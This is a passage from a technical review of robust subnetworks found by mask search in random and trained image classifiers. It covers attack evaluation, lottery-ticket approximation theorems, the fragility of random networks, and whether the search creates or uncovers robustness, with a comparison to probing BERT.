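Several checks can detect the problem. An attack that ignores gradients should not beat one that uses them, and adversarial images made for a different network should not lower accuracy more than images made for the network under test. Giving an attack more steps, more restarts or a different loss should not lower accuracy much. Accuracy should eventually fall to zero as the perturbation limit grows. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of these checks, using a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between attacks that can compute gradients and attacks that see only the network's outputs.

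AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of one network on the leaderboard, whose layers pass on only their largest outputs. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but fell to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, and another run of automatic PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, by contrast, FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two versions of PGD had missed, as expected when gradients are informative.

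Fu and colleagues' subnetworks pass the first two checks. Bandits, a gradient-free attack, left the ResNet-18 subnetwork with 10% of the weights at 63.82% robust accuracy, so it was much weaker than AutoAttack. Attacks made for other networks were also weaker. Robust accuracy was 5 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for the subnetwork with 20% of the weights, and about 4 points lower for the adversarially trained full network. The difference between these two drops is modest.

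The slow decline in accuracy at larger limits is a warning sign, but it appears just as clearly in adversarially trained full networks, and other teams have measured much steeper declines in such networks. Bandits was also a weak test, since even the full ResNet-18 kept 67% accuracy against it. A breakdown of AutoAttack's result by its four component attacks would be more informative, but Fu and colleagues do not give one.

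### Switching between subnetworks at random

Fu and colleagues used their subnetworks to build a defence called Random RST Switch (RST stands for robust scratch ticket). They took six subnetworks of one randomly initialized parent network, each keeping between 5% and 30% of its weights. For every image, the defence picks one of the six at random. This needs little extra storage because the six differ only in their masks.

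The idea depends on adversarial images transferring poorly from one subnetwork to another. PGD computes a perturbation from the gradient of one network. Another mask keeps different connections, which changes the gradient, so much of the perturbation has no effect. Images made for an adversarially trained full ResNet-18 reduced that network's accuracy to 50.2%, but random-parent subnetworks scored between 60% and 67% on the same images. They scored between 62% and 70% on images made for a subnetwork of the same size from a parent with different random weights.

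Fu and colleagues found that attacks also transfer poorly between subnetworks of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, so poor transfer is not limited to randomly initialized parent networks. Switching between those subnetworks gave robust accuracy that was 0.84 points higher.

In the basic test, the attacker picks one of the six subnetworks at random and runs PGD on it. The defence then makes its own choice. The two coincide one time in six. Suppose a subnetwork classifies 48% of the images made for it and 67% of those made for another. The expected accuracy is then

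$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 48\% + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 67\% \approx 64\%,$$

almost exactly what Fu and colleagues measured in the ResNet-18. Most of this figure reflects the attacker's wrong guesses. A better attacker would look for one perturbation that fools as many of the six as possible.

Fu and colleagues tried two such *adaptive* attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence in question. One, expectation over transformation (EOT), follows the average of the six subnetworks' gradients. The other attacks an ensemble whose output is the average of their six predictions. Robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were, in per cent:

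| | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, PGD on one subnetwork | 63.93 | 67.55 |
| Switching, average gradient (EOT) | 57.59 | 64.98 |
| Switching, average prediction | 59.05 | 62.10 |
| Switching, AutoAttack | 51.92 | 56.06 |
| Adversarially trained full network, PGD | 50.19 | 52.27 |
| Adversarially trained full network, AutoAttack | 46.39 | 49.66 |

Fu and colleagues conclude from the adaptive attacks that switching keeps a 7 to 10 point advantage over adversarial training. But AutoAttack, a general-purpose attack, did more damage than either adaptive attack. An attack that uses knowledge of all six subnetworks and still does less damage than a general-purpose one can't be close to the strongest possible, so we can learn little from the adaptive results about how robust the defence is.

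Dbouk and Shanbhag explain why attacks that average gradients can fail. For example, suppose a defence chooses at random between two linear classifiers that respond to perpendicular directions, and each classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.8. The attacker may move the image a distance of 1. Moving it straight towards one classifier's boundary fools that classifier, so the defence is right only half the time. The averaged gradient points diagonally between the two directions, so following it moves the image only 0.71 towards each boundary. This fools neither classifier, and the pair looks perfectly robust, because the attack targets an average classifier that the defence never uses. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for randomly chosen linear classifiers, PGD on the average loss can fail to find an adversarial perturbation even when one exists.

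Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time. For each, it adds the perturbation that best fools that classifier, rescales the total perturbation to the allowed size, and keeps the change unless it raises average accuracy. They tested ARC on randomized pairs of networks that an earlier team had trained with a method called BAT. Under PGD on the average loss, these pairs had seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network, an advantage much like that of switching in Fu and colleagues' basic test. Under ARC, the pairs were less robust than the single network in all five architectures.

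Switching between robust subnetworks should not fail as badly. If a subnetwork withstands every allowed perturbation of an image, it also withstands the one the attacker chooses to use against all six. The defence is therefore at least as robust as its six members are on average. In the ResNet-18, the four members for which Fu and colleagues give AutoAttack results average about 45% robust accuracy. If those figures are nearly exact and the other two members are similar, the defence's true robust accuracy is between about 45% and 52%. Its advantage over the full network could be between zero and about 5 percentage points.

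### Findings that do not depend on these measurements

Liu and colleagues also found robust subnetworks in random networks, using their own code and a stricter attack than Fu and colleagues. Their ±1 subnetwork, which kept 20% of the weights in every layer as in the original method, reached 43.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as the adversarially trained full ResNet-34. This is about as close to adversarial training as Fu and colleagues had come.

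Even Piras and colleagues' worst subnetwork still classified 14% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, whereas the standardly trained network on RobustBench classifies none correctly. Their low figures are evidence against the claim that random networks reliably yield subnetworks as robust as adversarially trained networks, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that a mask alone can give some robustness.

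The evidence is thinner for standardly trained parents. Sehwag and colleagues' 43.5% was measured only with PGD, and it would probably be a few points lower under AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues compared published PGD results for other pruning methods with their own AutoAttack results at similar sizes and found differences of 1.7 to 6.4 points. Accuracy is unlikely to fall to zero, though only an attack on that subnetwork could confirm this. These doubts do not affect the 53.0% certified accuracy of another subnetwork from the same parent.

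Neither re-run included Fu and colleagues' comparison of random and trained parent networks, so the ranking of the two still depends on one team's searches and on 20-step PGD.

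## Why should a random network contain a robust subnetwork at all?

A large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network up to a certain size, and some smaller networks are robust. Several theorems from 2020 onwards prove the first part. Robustness follows from them in a few lines of proof, although the theorems themselves do not deal with attacks.

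Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They consider a target network of $l$ layers whose weights are not too large, and a random parent network of $2l$ layers. If the parent is wide enough, then with high probability some mask brings its output within $\eta$ of the target's on every input of norm 1 or less. But the proof requires a very wide parent, with about $d^5l^2/\eta^2$ units per layer for a target with $d$ units per layer. For a two-layer target with 500 units per layer and $\eta = 0.01$, this is roughly $10^{18}$ units per layer, ignoring constant factors.

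*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) reduced the width to about $d\log(dl/\eta)$, or some 6,000 units in the same example, again ignoring constant factors. It used a better way of approximating a single weight.

### Building one weight from random numbers

When a single random layer is masked, each connection's weight is either zero or its random initial value, and neither is likely to match the target's weight. Both proofs therefore use two layers of the parent for each layer of the target, so that a signal $x$ can travel from an input to an output through many intermediate units. The path through unit $i$ multiplies $x$ by two random weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and so contributes $u_iv_ix$ to the output. The output is the sum of the contributions from the paths that the mask keeps.

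The units replace negative values with zero, so a path carries only positive signals if $u_i$ is positive and only negative signals if $u_i$ is negative. The proofs handle these two cases separately but in the same way.

Malach and colleagues keep one path for each case. The product along a random path falls within $\eta$ of the target weight with a probability roughly proportional to $\eta$, so they need on the order of $1/\eta$ paths to choose from. Pensia and colleagues keep several paths and add their products. Suppose five paths have the products 0.62, −0.35, 0.21, 0.88 and −0.14, and the target weight is 0.50. The best single path gives 0.62, an error of 0.12. Keeping 0.62 and −0.14 gives 0.48, an error of 0.02, and none of the 32 possible subsets does better. A sixth path would double the number of subsets to 64. If its product were −0.73, keeping all six would give 0.49, an error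 of 0.01.

The error shrinks quickly because the number of subsets doubles with every new number. A rough calculation for numbers drawn evenly between −1 and 1 gives these typical errors for a target of 0.50:

| Numbers drawn | Best single number | Best subset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.000002 |

Finding the best subset is known as the subset-sum problem. In 1998 George Lueker proved that on the order of $\log(1/\eta)$ random numbers are enough, with high probability, to bring every target between −0.5 and 0.5 within $\eta$ of some subset's sum. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proves a version for numbers on a grid, and the proof shows where the logarithm comes from. A target is reachable if some subset of the numbers drawn so far sums to it. A new number $X$ makes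 a target $z$ reachable if $z - X$ was already reachable, so it adds a shifted copy of the reachable set. Some of the copy overlaps with the original or falls outside the range, but on average the set still grows by at least an eighth until it covers half the range. After that, the uncovered part shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Because the set grows and the uncovered part shrinks by constant factors, only logarithmically many steps are needed.

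### From one weight to a whole network

To imitate a whole layer, Pensia and colleagues give each input its own group of intermediate units. All the outputs can share these groups, because each output has its own second-layer connections and can keep a different subset of them. Sharing keeps the width to about $d\log(dl/\eta)$. The errors of the individual weights add up within each layer and then across layers, so each weight has to be more accurate than the network as a whole. This requires little extra width, because the width grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

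A counting argument shows that one cannot do much better. A parent with $N$ weights has $2^N$ masks. A target layer with $d^2$ weights, each specified to a precision of $\eta$, can take about $(1/\eta)^{d^2}$ different forms. If the parent is to contain an imitation of each, then

$$2^N \ge (1/\eta)^{d^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge d^2\log_2(1/\eta).$$

Pensia and colleagues make this rigorous and conclude that their width is essentially optimal for networks of constant depth.

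They also carried out the construction for a trained two-layer network that classified 97.19% of handwritten digits correctly. For each of its 397,000 weights, they drew about 21 random numbers and used a solver to choose the best subset. The resulting network was just as accurate. The computation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

### From imitation to robustness

Let $f_c(x)$ be the target's score for class $c$ and $g_c(x)$ the subnetwork's. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\eta$ on any allowed input. Suppose also that, for an image $x$ with label $y$, the target's correct class leads every other class by more than $2\eta$ throughout the perturbation ball:

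$$f_y(x') - f_c(x') > 2\eta \qquad\text{for all } c \ne y \text{ and all } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

In the subnetwork, the correct score can be at most $\eta$ lower than in the target and a wrong score at most $\eta$ higher. Therefore

$$g_y(x') - g_c(x') \;\ge\; f_y(x') - f_c(x') - 2\eta \;>\; 0,$$

and no allowed perturbation changes the subnetwork's prediction. For example, if the target's lead is never smaller than 3.0 to 2.6 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the subnetwork's lead is at least 2.9 to 2.7.

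The subnetwork's true robust accuracy is thus at least the share of test images on which the target has such a margin. As $\eta$ shrinks, this share approaches the target's true robust accuracy. Any adversarially trained network that satisfies the theorem's assumptions can serve as the target.

The argument works only because the theorems bound the approximation error on every input. A subnetwork that approximated the robust network well only on average over natural images could still fail under attack, because an attacker would look for inputs where the approximation is poor.

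The theorems cover inputs of length up to 1, but a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. They extend to longer inputs if the error on short ones is proportionally smaller, here by a factor of 55. Each additional random number roughly halves the error, so this takes about six more numbers per weight, times the constant in the proof. Thin margins are also little obstacle to the existence of a robust subnetwork, since a target with margins a thousand times thinner needs only about ten more numbers per weight, times the same constant.

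This argument doesn't depend on what the random parent network computes. The same parent also contains subnetworks that approximate a fragile, standardly trained network and a network that misclassifies every cat as a dog, so the existence of a robust subnetwork isn't evidence that random weights favor robustness.

### Finding the mask

The proofs don't give a practical way to find the subnetwork. Malach and colleagues point out that an efficient method guaranteed to find the best mask in a random three-layer network would also find the best two-layer network for any data. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do that in general.

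Pensia and colleagues' solver avoided this difficulty because it was given the target's weights, which split the problem into many small ones. Kumar and colleagues solved as many subset-sum problems as a ResNet-50 has weights, about 25 million, in about 33 minutes on one processor. But they stress that the target is only a device in the proof and is unknown in practice. A mask search has only a loss to guide it, and building a robust subnetwork with the solver would require first training a robust network, which is much of what the approach was meant to avoid.

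Experiments on Fashion-MNIST by Christopherson and colleagues show that a search can miss a better mask. When the share of weights kept fell from 10% to 5%, edge-popup's clean accuracy dropped from 77.7% to 60.6%. Movement-pruning masks that also kept 5% averaged 71.9% when applied to the same random networks with their original weights. Results varied by about 7 points between runs, less than the average gap of 11.3 points.

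### The price of a small subnetwork

The theorems involve a trade-off between the parent's size and the share of its weights that the mask keeps. In Malach and colleagues' construction, the subnetwork has only a constant factor more weights than the target, but the parent is enormous. Pensia and colleagues' parent is much smaller, but typical subsets contain about half the available numbers. In their digit experiment, the approximation used 3.7 million numbers, or about nine of the 21 available for each weight.

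A mask can keep a smaller share of the numbers if the parent network starts with more of them. With 200 numbers per weight, a mask that keeps 1% has 19,900 pairs to choose from, and the best pair is usually accurate enough. But this parent is almost ten times as large as one with 21 numbers per weight. The theorems also don't specify how many weights to keep in each layer when the target is unknown, and the searches were very sensitive to that choice.

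The published robust subnetworks don't seem to follow either construction. Liu and colleagues' ±1 subnetwork has 213,000 weights. If it were imitating a target of about the same size, it would have one connection for each of the target's weights, and a single connection with a weight of +1 or −1 can't match an arbitrary weight. Fu and colleagues' random ResNet-18 was no larger than the adversarially trained network that its subnetworks nearly matched, whereas the theorems require a parent twice as deep and many times wider. These results don't contradict the theorems, because the theorems guarantee an imitation of every possible target, and a search needs just one network that does well on the data. But the theorems don't predict these successes at the sizes where researchers found them.

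Malach and colleagues' results bear more directly on the experiments about which parts to remove. They prove that removing whole units from a two-layer random network is no more powerful than keeping all the random units and training only the output weights. Earlier work showed that such a model can't efficiently approximate even a single ordinary unit. This fits Fu and colleagues' failure to find robust subnetworks by removing whole channels, although their networks were convolutional and much deeper.

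### Attention and low-precision weights

The first theorems cover fully connected networks, and later work extended them to convolutional ones. Attention needed a different argument. An attention mechanism multiplies its inputs by two matrices, called query and key, and compares the results. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* merges the target's query and key matrices into one. The random parent's query and key matrices then serve as the two layers that the subset-sum construction needs, so no extra depth is required. The same argument applies to the value and output matrices, which produce the mechanism's output.

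For an input dimension $d$ and $H$ attention heads, a hidden dimension of about $d\log(Hd^{3/2}/\eta)$ is enough, and the error bound does not grow with the length of the input sequence. In a synthetic test, the error followed $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$, where $n$ is the hidden dimension, so it halved with about every 12 added dimensions. The proof extends to whole transformers only if they have no normalization layers, but practical transformers have them. Because the proof bounds the error for all input vectors up to a given norm, the margin argument also applies to attacks that perturb the vectors representing words.

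Searches in random transformers have been less successful than the theory might suggest. On CIFAR-10, Tsayag and Lindenbaum reached 76% clean accuracy with 10% of the weights of a ViT-base. With half the weights of a Swin-T, another image transformer, they reached 80%, compared with 87% for a trained Swin-T. They did not test either subnetwork against adversarial attacks.

*Quantization vs Pruning* (Kumar and Natale, 2025) extends the analysis to weights of limited precision, which lie on a grid such as the multiples of 1/128. A subset of random numbers can then sum to the target weight exactly, so the subnetwork can reproduce the target exactly. In that case the margin argument holds with $\eta = 0$, and the subnetwork is exactly as robust as the target, however thin the margins are. The required width is about $d\log(1/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the grid spacing, and Kumar and Natale prove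 that this is optimal for two-layer parents.

Their bound on the probability of failure shrinks slowly as precision increases. Kumar and colleagues made it shrink exponentially and allowed for approximate as well as exact imitation. In their formula, the width depends on

$$\log\frac{1+\gamma}{\eta+\gamma}.$$

As the grid becomes finer and $\gamma$ approaches zero, this becomes Pensia and colleagues' $\log(1/\eta)$. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the result for exact imitation.

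### Random networks are easily fooled

Another series of theorems shows that random networks are very fragile, so it may seem odd that they contain robust subnetworks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies a random network with one output, whose sign is the prediction. The input has length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the number of input values. The output's magnitude and the length of its gradient are both typically about 1, and the network is nearly linear over a large region around the input. Moving the input a distance of about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that brings the output closer to zero, is therefore enough to change the output's sign. This distance is $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring constant factors.

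In their experiments, a single gradient step of suitable size flipped the sign of the network's output for all 10,000 samples once the network had more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way when large enough.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a similar result for networks of any fixed depth. It also shows that some extremely deep random networks compute almost the same output for every input, which makes adversarial examples unlikely but leaves the network useless as a classifier. Both theorems limit the network's width. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes that limit by showing that the network only has to be nearly linear along the gradient.

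These results concern typical networks, so they are compatible with the lottery ticket theorems. The results apply when the input is fixed first and the weights are then drawn independently at random. A mask search uses labels and attacked images to choose which of the drawn weights to keep, so the surviving weights are no longer independent draws. A mask chosen at random would keep the weights independent, and its subnetwork would probably be as easy to fool as the parent network.

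Good masks can exist but be extremely rare. Suppose a random subset had a 1% chance of coming close enough to any given weight in Pensia and colleagues' digit network. A random mask would then match all 397,000 weights with probability $10^{-794{,}000}$.

Bubeck and colleagues' fragility theorem does not rule out every mask at once. It allows exceptions with some small probability $p$, and the length of the perturbation it needs grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$. A network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ masks, so excluding exceptions among all of them by adding up their probabilities would require $p$ below $2^{-N}$ and a perturbation with length of order $\sqrt N$. A network normally has many more weights than inputs, so this perturbation would be longer than the image itself, and the theorem's other conditions would also fail.

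A single linear unit shows how a mask can remove the fragility. The unit has 3,072 inputs, each +1 or −1, and random weights scaled so that the output typically has a magnitude of about 0.8. The positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so an attacker can flip the output's sign by changing each input by little more than 1/55. A mask that removes every weight whose sign differs from that of its input leaves about half the weights, all of which push the output up. An attacker who changes every input equally then has to change each by 1, its full magnitude, to bring the output down to zero. But this mask works for only one image. A robust classifier needs one mask that works for thousands of images, which is why the parent has to be large and the mask is hard to find.

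## Does the search uncover robustness or create it?

A large random network contains robust subnetworks in much the same sense as a page of random letters contains the message "meet at noon". Given about 26 random letters for each letter of the message, anyone can produce it by crossing out the letters that don't belong. The person choosing which letters to cross out creates the message, much as the search creates the robustness. By contrast, someone who crosses out everything in a newspaper article except the headline uncovers text that was already there to read.

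Mask search also works only by deleting, and its results fit either account. Under the outweighing account, the search uncovers robust features that the parent already computes. Under the raw-material account, it assembles them from the parent's weights, so choosing a mask is a form of adversarial training with binary parameters. Adversarially trained parents yield the most robust subnetworks, so what the parent computes clearly matters. But random parents, which compute nothing useful, still yielded more robust subnetworks than standardly trained parents did.

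### "Without any model training"

Fu and colleagues say that their subnetworks are robust "without any model training". This is true if training means changing weights, as it does for Ramanujan and colleagues, who call it "synonymous with learning the values of the weights". But over 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, the search attacked 8 million images and made about 31,000 gradient updates to some 11 million scores. It used a standard optimizer for training weights, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold twice. Fu and colleagues credit the robustness to this search process, which they describe as "training the model architectures".

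One of Liu and colleagues' own baselines makes mask search look similar to adversarial training, though they call it a "fundamentally different philosophy." In that baseline, every weight is −1 or +1, and adversarial training chooses between the two. In their subnetworks, mask search decides whether each weight keeps its fixed value of −1 or +1 or becomes zero. Both methods use attacked images to choose between two values for each weight, so it would be odd to call only one of them training.

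Zhou, Lan and colleagues argue in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) that masking is a form of training. They studied Frankle and Carbin's procedure of training, pruning, resetting and retraining a network. The final network was better when the removed weights were fixed at zero than when they were fixed at their initial values. They suspected that most of these weights had been moving towards zero during the first training, so that removing them completed the move. To test this, they set a removed weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. This worked as well as setting every removed weight to zero, and better when few weights remained. Doing the reverse was worse than zeroing removed weights at random.

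A mask can therefore transfer some of what a network learned in training to an untrained network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a random network scores about 10%, with or without a random mask. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the weights that were largest after training and reset them to their random initial values, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. It reached 80% when the mask favored large weights that had also kept their sign. Learning the mask directly gave 95.3%. When they also gave all weights in a layer the same magnitude and rescaled the ones the mask kept, a learned mask reached 98.0%, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights.

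Two of the CIFAR-10 networks overfitted so much during the mask search that it had to be stopped early. A randomly initialized parent network has never been exposed to the training images, so anything in the subnetwork that is specific to those images must have come in through the mask.

*Slot Machines* (2021) makes selection even harder to distinguish from training. It gives each connection several fixed random values and learns which one to use. With eight values per connection, a six-layer network did better on CIFAR-10 than the same network with ordinary training. Choosing among eight values takes 3 bits per connection, compared with at most 1 bit for a mask entry and 32 bits for a weight stored in the usual way. The three methods therefore differ only in how finely they can adjust each connection.

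*Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses a single fixed random network for thousands of tasks, learning a separate mask for each. The network is unlikely to have performed all these tasks before the masks were learned.

Mask search is therefore a kind of training, but that doesn't settle where the robustness found in a trained parent comes from. When someone trains only the last layer of a good image classifier for a new task, most of what the resulting network can do comes from the earlier layers. The same may be true of mask search, so it is more useful to ask how much the search has to add.

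### How much a mask can hold

The number of masks that keep $k$ of $N$ weights is $\binom{N}{k}$. If $q = k/N$ is the share kept, then for large $N$

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{qN} \approx N\,H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

where $H$ is the binary entropy. Specifying one of these masks takes about $N\,H(q)$ bits. The total is nearly the same if every layer has to keep the same share. For a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million weights, this gives:

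| Share kept | Bits per weight in the parent | Bits in total | Bits per surviving weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 11.2 million | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 5.2 million | 4.7 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3.2 million | 5.7 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.9 million | 8.1 |

The labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up about 166,000 bits, so a mask that keeps 5% of the weights could store them 19 times over.

The last column can be compared with ordinary small networks. Sehwag and colleagues rounded the weights of their compressed robust networks to 8 bits and lost less than half a percentage point of robust accuracy. A mask that keeps 1% of the weights also has about 8 bits for each weight it keeps. So in principle, a mask can hold roughly as much information as a small robust network needs.

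The total is an upper limit on how much information the search can add to the network. Apart from the batch normalization statistics, everything the search learns from the images is stored in the mask, and a mask can't hold more information than the logarithm of the number of possible masks.

The search may contribute much less information than the mask takes to store. Part of a mask reflects the random starting scores and the order of the images, and part has no effect, such as the choice of connections into a channel that has no outgoing connections. More importantly, many masks may work equally well. If a fraction $f$ of all masks of a given size are robust, selecting any one of the robust masks takes only about $\log_2(1/f)$ bits. If one mask in a million is robust, that is about 20 bits, although the mask itself would still take millions of bits to store.

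If a parent network already computes robust features, robust masks should be much more common in it than in a random network, and the search should need to supply fewer bits. The fraction $f$ of masks that are robust is unknown for both kinds of parent, and random sampling can't measure it when it is small. If 1,000 random masks all failed, we could conclude only that $f$ is probably below 0.3%, and therefore that the search supplies more than about 8 bits.

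### The same dispute about probes

Researchers who study language models have faced a similar problem. They often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors may encode that property, or the probe may have learned the task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a task with nothing to find. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these tags only by memorizing them word by word. The accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task is the probe's *selectivity*. These are their results, in per cent, for probes of ELMo, an early language model:

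| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real task, but the second would have scored almost as well on meaningless tags. On another task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on the control than on the real task. Training on fewer sentences made the part-of-speech probes more selective, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions.

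*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the method because a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probed model was random, so the control depends on the model as well as the probe. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. For mask search, the criticism suggests running each control on the same parent network as the real search.

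### Masks as probes

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks themselves as probes. They froze BERT's weights and learned a mask, together with a new output layer, for each of three language tasks. They then repeated this with random weights in BERT's encoder, the part that combines words in context, and finally with random word vectors as well. The results were, in per cent:

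| | Pretrained BERT | Random encoder | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Named entity recognition | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

In parsing, masking a pretrained encoder scored 33 points higher than masking a random one. Masking could not make up for the lack of pretraining, although training all the weights of the same random encoder reached 79.1%. Most of the ability to parse must therefore have come from BERT. The evidence is weaker for part-of-speech tagging, where using a random encoder lowered the score by only 6 points, probably because a word's tag depends largely on the word itself.

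Cao and colleagues also tested masks of different sizes. Their standard mask kept or removed whole neurons, which takes about 55,000 bits, and their smallest used one bit for each of the encoder's 72 weight matrices. Even with 72 bits, the probe was highly accurate at tagging and parsing, while the accuracy of an ordinary probe fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. Seventy-two bits are too few to encode the rules of English grammar, but this count excludes the new output layer, which may have learned some of the task.

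One study of BERT concludes that masks reveal what a model already captures. Its comparison with random encoders supports this for masks over whole neurons. Masks over individual weights, which would have 42 million entries, were tested only on the pretrained model. The experiments on image classifiers show that such fine-grained masks can create a great deal from random weights.

Later work sometimes overlooks this. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, cite Cao and colleagues for the claim that a mask does not learn much of the task. They trained a small transformer to translate from English to Japanese, and it correctly translated 47.0% of test sentences with a structure missing from its training data. They then learned a mask using half of these sentences, and the resulting subnetwork correctly translated 91.4% of the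 other half. They infer that part of the trained model already implemented a solution, but they do not report running the same search in a random transformer, which would have been the obvious way to check this.

Two of their other results do suggest that the mask couldn't supply everything. For a second unfamiliar structure, the same kind of search reached only 57.0%, and just 12.4% when the task was to turn sentences into logical formulas. When they searched the translation model at successive stages of its training, the subnetworks kept improving, although the full model's accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences hardly rose. The same experiment on an image classifier during standard training would show whether learning from clean images adds or destroys material for robust subnetworks.

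### Controls for robust subnetworks

These experiments suggest six controls for a robust subnetwork found in a standardly trained image classifier.

| Control | What it would show | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same search in a random parent | How much robustness the search can produce without a trained parent | Yes, Fu and colleagues |
| Random mask with the same number of weights in each layer | Whether thinning out the network is enough | In random networks and in BERT; apparently not in this case |
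| Search on clean images only, followed by an attack | Whether any well-chosen mask is enough | In BERT; apparently not in this case |
| Search on few images or few classes, tested on the rest | Whether the parent supplies what the search was not shown | Only for numbers of images, in an adversarially trained parent |
| Search with shuffled labels | How much the mask can memorize | Apparently only for trained weights |
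| Limit on the bits in the mask | How much the search has to specify | For language tasks; partly for random image classifiers |

In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the trained parent yielded much more robust subnetworks than the random one, but in Fu and colleagues' experiment the random parent did better. The search can thus create at least as much robustness as it finds in a standardly trained parent. This doesn't show that it created the robustness in the trained parent too, because a search that can build robust features from random weights might still use existing ones.

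A random mask would almost certainly leave a standardly trained network fragile. It should keep the same number of weights in each layer as the learned mask, because Liu and colleagues' results depended heavily on how the weights were divided among layers. A stricter control would shuffle the learned mask only within each channel. Any remaining robustness would then come from how many connections each channel keeps, not which ones.

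One test is to search for a subnetwork using only clean images, then check whether it is robust. Sehwag and colleagues' subnetwork with 95.0% clean accuracy would suit this test, but they do not report its accuracy under attack. In BERT, masks learned without attacks brought no robustness. The same result here would show that the search needs attacked images, but we would expect that whether the search uncovers robustness or creates it, because even robust features already in the parent network can't be identified without attacks.

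If the parent network already has robust features, a search might need only a few images or classes to pick them out, whereas building them should take many. Needing many images is still poor evidence that a parent has nothing to uncover. Sehwag and colleagues' search began to help only at about 5,000 images, even though its parent was adversarially trained and certainly had robust features. Success with very few images would be much more informative.

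The number of epochs is no better a guide to whether the search uncovers robustness or creates it. In the same kind of parent, five epochs of search gave most of the benefit. The search may only have had to find robustness that was already there, but it also started with a good mask, because its initial scores came from the trained weights. In both tests, Sehwag and colleagues also fine-tuned the weights before measuring robustness, and the first test kept only 1% of the weights, so part of the difficulty was making the network small. Neither test shows how many images or epochs it takes to find a robust subnetwork in a standardly trained parent.

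The version with few classes could show more. The search would use images from all ten classes, so that the subnetwork learns to classify them all, but would attack only those from, say, five. The test would then attack all ten. Ordinary adversarial training on five classes might also make a network somewhat more robust on the others, so the result would need a random parent for comparison. If the subnetwork from the standardly trained parent were clearly more robust than the one from the random parent on the classes not attacked during the search, that would be good evidence of robust features that the search did not build.

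**Shuffled labels.** *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes the standard test of how much a network can memorize. The test replaces every training label with a random one and trains the network as usual, but without altered copies of the images. Networks with trained weights fit these labels perfectly and learn nothing that helps with new images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that memorized the same random labels still disagree considerably on new images.

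A mask has more than enough bits to memorize the CIFAR-10 labels, but whether a search can find such a mask, and make it withstand attacks, seems to be unknown. A test could compare how well the search fits shuffled and real labels on attacked training images. It couldn't use new images, because accuracy on new images with random labels can't beat chance. If the search fitted shuffled labels nearly as well as real ones, we could infer little about the parent from its success on the training images. The subnetworks do classify new images under attack, so they have not merely memorized the training set. But ordinary adversarial training generalizes too, so this doesn't show that the robustness came from the parent.

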